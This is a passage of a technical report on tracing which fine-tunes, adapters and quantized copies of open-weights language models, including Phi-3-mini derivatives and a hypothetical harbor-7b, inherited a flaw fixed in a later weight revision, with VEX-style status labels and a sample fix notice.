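In a chain of derivatives, the investigator has to repeat the procedure for each link. Suppose Clinicsoft rebuilds clinic-notes-7b on the corrected weights in May and keeps the repository name. A GGUF copy uploaded in June could contain either version, so the investigator first has to find out which revision of clinic-notes-7b it came from. But if every version of the parent predates the fix, the date of the copy doesn't matter. A merge has several parents, and the test is necessary if any of them is flawed.

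If the fix was released in a new repository, the full base name shows which release a derivative was built from. Microsoft released Phi-3.5-mini that way, and Hugging Face's *Phi 3.5 mini instruct* describes it as an update over the June 2024 release of Phi-3-mini. Informal names can still confuse readers. Users called the June 2024 weights "Phi-3.1", which sounds like a separate repository between Phi-3 and Phi-3.5.

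A derivative can also be older than the flaw. Suppose the training that produced W2 corrected the doses but made harbor-7b invent patient names. A derivative uploaded on 5 March, before W2, cannot have inherited the second flaw, so it is "not affected" by it, but its base is in the affected range for the dose flaw. CISA lists "vulnerable code not present" as a reason for this status and gives the example of code added in a later version than the one in the product.

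If a developer reverts a fix, evidence that a derivative postdates the fix no longer favours the corrected weights. Suppose example-lab restores the original weights, W1, on 5 May but keeps the new configuration from 2 April. A derivative uploaded on 20 May with that configuration could have either set of weights, whereas without the reversal the configuration would have pointed to the corrected weights, W2. Comparing the weights directly avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on the order of the commits.

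Reversals are also a reason to list revisions one by one. CISA's use-case guide, *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), recommends this over ranges where possible and warns that a statement about "all versions" includes future ones. A builder who declares every version of a derivative unaffected would be including weights that don't exist yet.

Finally, a derivative of an affected base may pass the test because its builder corrected the flaw without the developer's help. If the derivative never had the flaw, its status is "not affected", with a written explanation because none of the listed reasons covers training. If an earlier revision of the derivative failed, that revision is "affected" and the later one is "fixed".

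A model that gives no dangerous answers to 200 test questions could still have a true rate of dangerous answers of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A builder could also pass the test by training on the published questions without fixing the wider fault, so the developer should keep some questions private.

### Adapters across a fix

A separate adapter contains only the trained change *BA*, so whether it runs with the fix depends on the base each user loads. If no revision is recorded, a new download gets the current base, even if the builder trained on a different one.

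| Trained on | Loaded onto | Result |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | W1 | The combination the builder trained, with the flawed base |
| W1 | W2 | A corrected base, in a combination the builder may never have tested |
| W2 | W2 | The combination the builder trained, with the corrected base |
| W2 | W1 | A flawed base, although the builder trained on the corrected one |

Suppose two hospitals use the same adapter, trained on *W*₁. Northside's server has no internet access and runs a copy of harbor-7b from February, so its model is *W*₁ + *BA*. Eastside downloaded the base when it set up its server in April, so its model is *W*₂ + *BA*. If Northside reports a dangerous answer, Eastside may be unable to reproduce it, even though both have the same adapter commit and base model name.

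Old combinations remain mainly on offline machines, in prebuilt software images, and where someone has pinned the base. Rebuilding Northside's software in May could unintentionally change the model.

The second combination may still be unsafe. If *V* is the developer's correction, the weights become *W*₁ + *V* + *BA*, which still includes the correction. But the effects of *V* and *BA* on the model's answers don't simply add, and *BA* may weaken *V*'s effect. The adapter may also perform worse on its own task, because the builder fitted it to *W*₁.

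Pinning also has a drawback. If the builder pins the adapter to C2, everyone who follows the pin gets the flaw along with the tested combination. Without a pin, users get the fix, but the adapter hasn't been tested with it. The builder should test the adapter on C5 and then move the pin, or retrain the adapter if it performs badly.

The open case arises with *Phi-3-mini-finetuned-qa*, Mufaddalk's adapter for answering questions from a given passage. The loading code on its page requests `microsoft/Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct` without a revision, so a deployer has to look in the download cache to know which weights are running.

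A VEX statement should cover the adapter together with the base revision it is loaded on, because that revision determines whether the base has the flaw. The format lets an author name a subcomponent within a product, so one statement can cover the adapter with base revisions C1 to C3 and another the adapter with C4 to C6. The revision used in training still matters for repeating the builder's results.

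### A worked case with Phi-3-mini derivatives

Suppose the original Phi-3-mini weights had a flaw, invented here for illustration, that the June 2024 re-release removed. Suppose also that the flaw was in both the 4k and 128k versions, which differ in how much text they accept, and that it survives fine-tuning and quantizing. Whether a derivative has the flaw then depends only on which base weights it was built from.

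The investigator first needs to identify the revision that contains the fix. Protect AI's *microsoft / Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct* lists a commit called "Update model (#77)" directly after one that added a setting called `attention_bias`. In the older history on Hugging Face, no commit title after the initial upload suggests new weights. The old weights therefore probably stayed the same from the initial upload through the `attention_bias` commit. Hashes of the weight files could confirm this.

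The date beside the update in Protect AI's list, 20 October 2024, is when the company last scanned the commit. Anyone who took it for the commit date would place the fix more than three months too late and could mistake new weights for old ones.

Microsoft's *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct* gives May and June 2024 as the training dates and June as the release date. A copy of the repository's file list from 12 March 2025 shows Microsoft's update as eight months old, which suggests it was made around July. The 128k model's "June" update arrived on 1 July 2024, when the Microsoft account gargamit (2024) opened the change in *Update model* and a colleague merged it.

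A cautious cut-off is 1 June. Weights uploaded before then predate the fix. Those uploaded in June or early July need an exact comparison of times, and for later uploads the date alone isn't enough to tell.

Requests for an update are a good place to look for old derivatives. In *Update for the june 2024 update of the Phi 3 model ?*, BernardH asked for a new version of a fine-tune that answers questions from supplied documents. The fine-tune's model card on Hugging Face gives the 128k model as the base but doesn't specify a revision. TroyDoesAI's *Phi-3-Context-Obedient-RAG* lists the weight files as nine months old in February 2025, which dates them to about May 2024. Featherless' *TroyDoesAI/Phi-3-Context-Obedient-RAG* (2024) gives 8 May as the publication date. Both dates are before the June update, so the original weights are the only candidate.

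Pruna AI's *TroyDoesAI-Phi-3-Context-Obedient-RAG-GGUF-smashed* contains quantized copies of that fine-tune from about August 2024, after the re-release. That date alone doesn't show which base revision they came from, but the fine-tune's weights were from May, so the copies have the old base too. Hugging Face's *Phi-3-Context-Obedient-RAG-GGUF*, another quantized copy, repeats the fine-tune's model card, which names the base without a revision.

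softwareweaver, in *Updating the model to new Phi-3*, made a similar request about a version that runs in web browsers. Xenova, in *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct_fp16*, had published it as a single commit, a duplicate of another repository. Xenova made that commit on 7 May 2024, which rules out the new weights without any need to trace the earlier links. The source repository needs more care. In Xenova, in *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct*, the latest README and configuration edits are about ten months newer than the weights, so its last-modified date would suggest a much later model.

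ManniX-ITA's request in *Update Phi-3 mini to June 2024 release?* concerned a LLaVA model, which accepts images as well as text. XTuner, a fine-tuning project, publishes such a model in several formats and names Phi-3-mini-4k as its base in the card's text, again without a revision. In one of these repositories, XTuner added the weights in the initial commit, around April 2024. The other formats need to be checked separately, as does Ollama's *llava-phi3*, a packaged LLaVA fine-tune of the same base with 187,200 downloads.

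None of the three requests shows a reply. They suggest that the users thought the models were old, but the dates carry the conclusion.

Some builders clearly identified the new weights. LM Studio's *Phi-3.1 mini 4k instruct by Microsoft* warns that "this is NOT the same model as before". RachidAR put the update in the title of *RachidAR/Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct-Q6_K-GGUF (June 2024 Update)*. Another set of GGUF files on Hugging Face is labeled "July 2024 update", probably for the same re-release, so a search for "June" would miss it.

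Publishers sometimes update derivatives in place too. In *Update model* on 4 July, depasquale replaced the files of an 8-bit copy and linked to Microsoft's repository. That copy's status depends on whether a user has the revision from before or after the change.

Microsoft's own conversion appears not to have been updated. Willison (2024, *microsoft/Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct-gguf*) ran it on 23 April. Around September, the file list in Microsoft's *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct-gguf* still showed only three commits, the latest of which was a README edit. A user who chose this conversion because it came from the developer would have received the old weights.

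Other conversions are less clear. ukung's GGUF files are unlabelled, but they were uploaded on 20 May, early enough to show that they predate the update. ZeroWw uploaded the files in *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct-GGUF* around August, but another part of the repository dates from about June, so the builder may have downloaded the base before the update. About 12 hours after Microsoft changed its files, HenkPoley asked a builder to state which weights a conversion used, in *Maybe note in the readme if this uses the new 'June release'*. The files in aisuko's *Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct-gguf* have only approximate ages, and HenkPoley's question has no visible answer.

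| Derivative | Main evidence | Candidate weights | Status for the invented flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| `TroyDoesAI/Phi-3-Context-Obedient-RAG` | Weights from about May 2024 | Original | Affected |
| Pruna AI's quantized copies of it | The parent's weights are from May | Original | Affected |
| `Xenova/Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct_fp16` | One commit, 7 May | Original | Affected |
| `xtuner/llava-phi-3-mini-xtuner` | Weights from about April | Original | Affected |
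| ukung's GGUF files | Uploaded on 20 May | Original | Affected |
| Microsoft's GGUF files, around September 2024 | Online in April, with no later weights visible | Original | Affected |
| The 8-bit copy after 4 July | An update that links to Microsoft's files | New | Fixed |
| LM Studio's "Phi-3.1" | An explicit statement | New | Fixed |
| RachidAR's GGUF file | Title and copied release notes | New | Fixed |
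| ZeroWw's GGUF files | Uploaded around August, no revision | Original or new | Under investigation |
| aisuko's GGUF file | No exact date, no answer | Original or new | Under investigation |

The three "fixed" rows rely on what the builders wrote. A weight comparison would give firmer evidence. No derivative is labeled "not affected", because the invented flaw was present from the first release and no derivative can be older than that release.

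### What to assume about unresolved derivatives

Users still have to decide what to do while a derivative is under investigation. Suppose 1,000 derivatives of harbor-7b have an unresolved base, and 300 of them have the flaw. Four hundred appeared within 20 days of the fix, and 200 of those are flawed. The other 600 appeared later, and 100 of those are flawed.

A needless warning makes someone test or replace a sound model. If we count that as 1 unit of harm, a missed flaw does more, but how much more depends on the flaw.

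| Default | Sound models flagged | Flawed models missed | Total cost if a miss costs 2 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all as affected | 700 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Treat all as unaffected | 0 | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Treat only the first 400 as affected | 200 | 100 | 400 | 1,200 |

If *p* is the share of flawed models in a group, treating the whole group as affected is better when missing one flawed model does more harm than (1 − *p*)/*p* needless warnings. That threshold is 1 for the early group and 5 for the later one. Users should therefore treat all 1,000 models as affected if the flaw involves dangerous drug doses, but warning only the early group makes more sense if it involves untidy formatting.

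These defaults are policies for users, and nobody should publish them as findings. The published status should stay "under investigation". A builder who writes "affected" for all 1,000 would be wrong 700 times, and readers might start to ignore the label.

Resolving the cases may take less work than arguing about the default. At 14 GB each, the 1,000 models come to 14 TB, which takes about 31 hours to download at one gigabit per second. One organization could make the comparisons for everyone, although some full fine-tunes would remain unclear.

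### What a developer should publish with a fix

The developer can supply most of what the procedure needs while the facts are fresh. A notice for harbor-7b might look like this, with C1 and the other labels standing for full commit hashes:

```yaml
model: example-lab/harbor-7b
flaw: dangerous drug doses in medical answers
component: weights
affected_revisions: [C1, C2, C3]
affected_weights_sha256: [hash of each W1 file]
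affected_tensors_sha256: [hash of each W1 tensor]
fix_revision: C4
fix_first_available: 2026-03-10T02:00:00Z
test: 200 dosing questions, with settings and threshold
own_conversions:
  example-lab/harbor-7b-GGUF: affected, replacement pending
adapters: retest on C4 before moving the pin
old_weights: available to investigators on request
```

The hashes cover re-uploads, and the date is when the corrected weights first became available outside the company. Listing the developer's own conversions would prevent the confusion that Microsoft's GGUF files could cause.

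In its notice for Phi-3-mini, Microsoft identified only the old commit and gave no exact date or file hashes. It invited the community to make conversions to other formats.

A new name would also have helped. In Hugging Face's *Uploaded GGUF and exl2 as Phi 3.1*, a user who had converted the new weights told Microsoft that people might assume it had "just updated the README". The user published the conversions as Phi 3.1, which distinguishes them from copies of the old model.

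### Keeping flawed weights available

A serious objection to leaving old revisions online is that people can build new derivatives from weights the developer knows are faulty. Anyone can still download the old revisions, and scripts that pin the old commit keep working. If the flaw makes the model easy to misuse, some people will seek out the old version for that reason.

Deleting the weights would stop some of this, but private copies would remain, pinned adapters would break, and investigators would lose the best way to find existing flawed derivatives. For an ordinary flaw, the developer can move `main` to the corrected weights, put a warning on the old revision and offer the old files only on request. People who load the model by name then get the fix, and investigators can still request the old files for comparison.

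If the flaw is dangerous, the developer can publish a sample of the old weights instead of the full set. Most of the weight tests work on single tensors, so ten large matrices and the normalization weights could be enough to identify many derivatives. Ten matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 take up about 336 MB, or 2.4% of harbor-7b, and nobody can run the old model from them. Someone could copy them into the corrected model, so the developer should check before publishing that this doesn't bring the flaw back. The developer could instead keep all the old weights private and compare derivatives on request, but builders would then have to trust the answer.

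If the old weight files contain malicious code, the developer should remove them and publish their hashes. It can keep the tensors available in a format that cannot run code, so investigators still have everything they need for the comparison.
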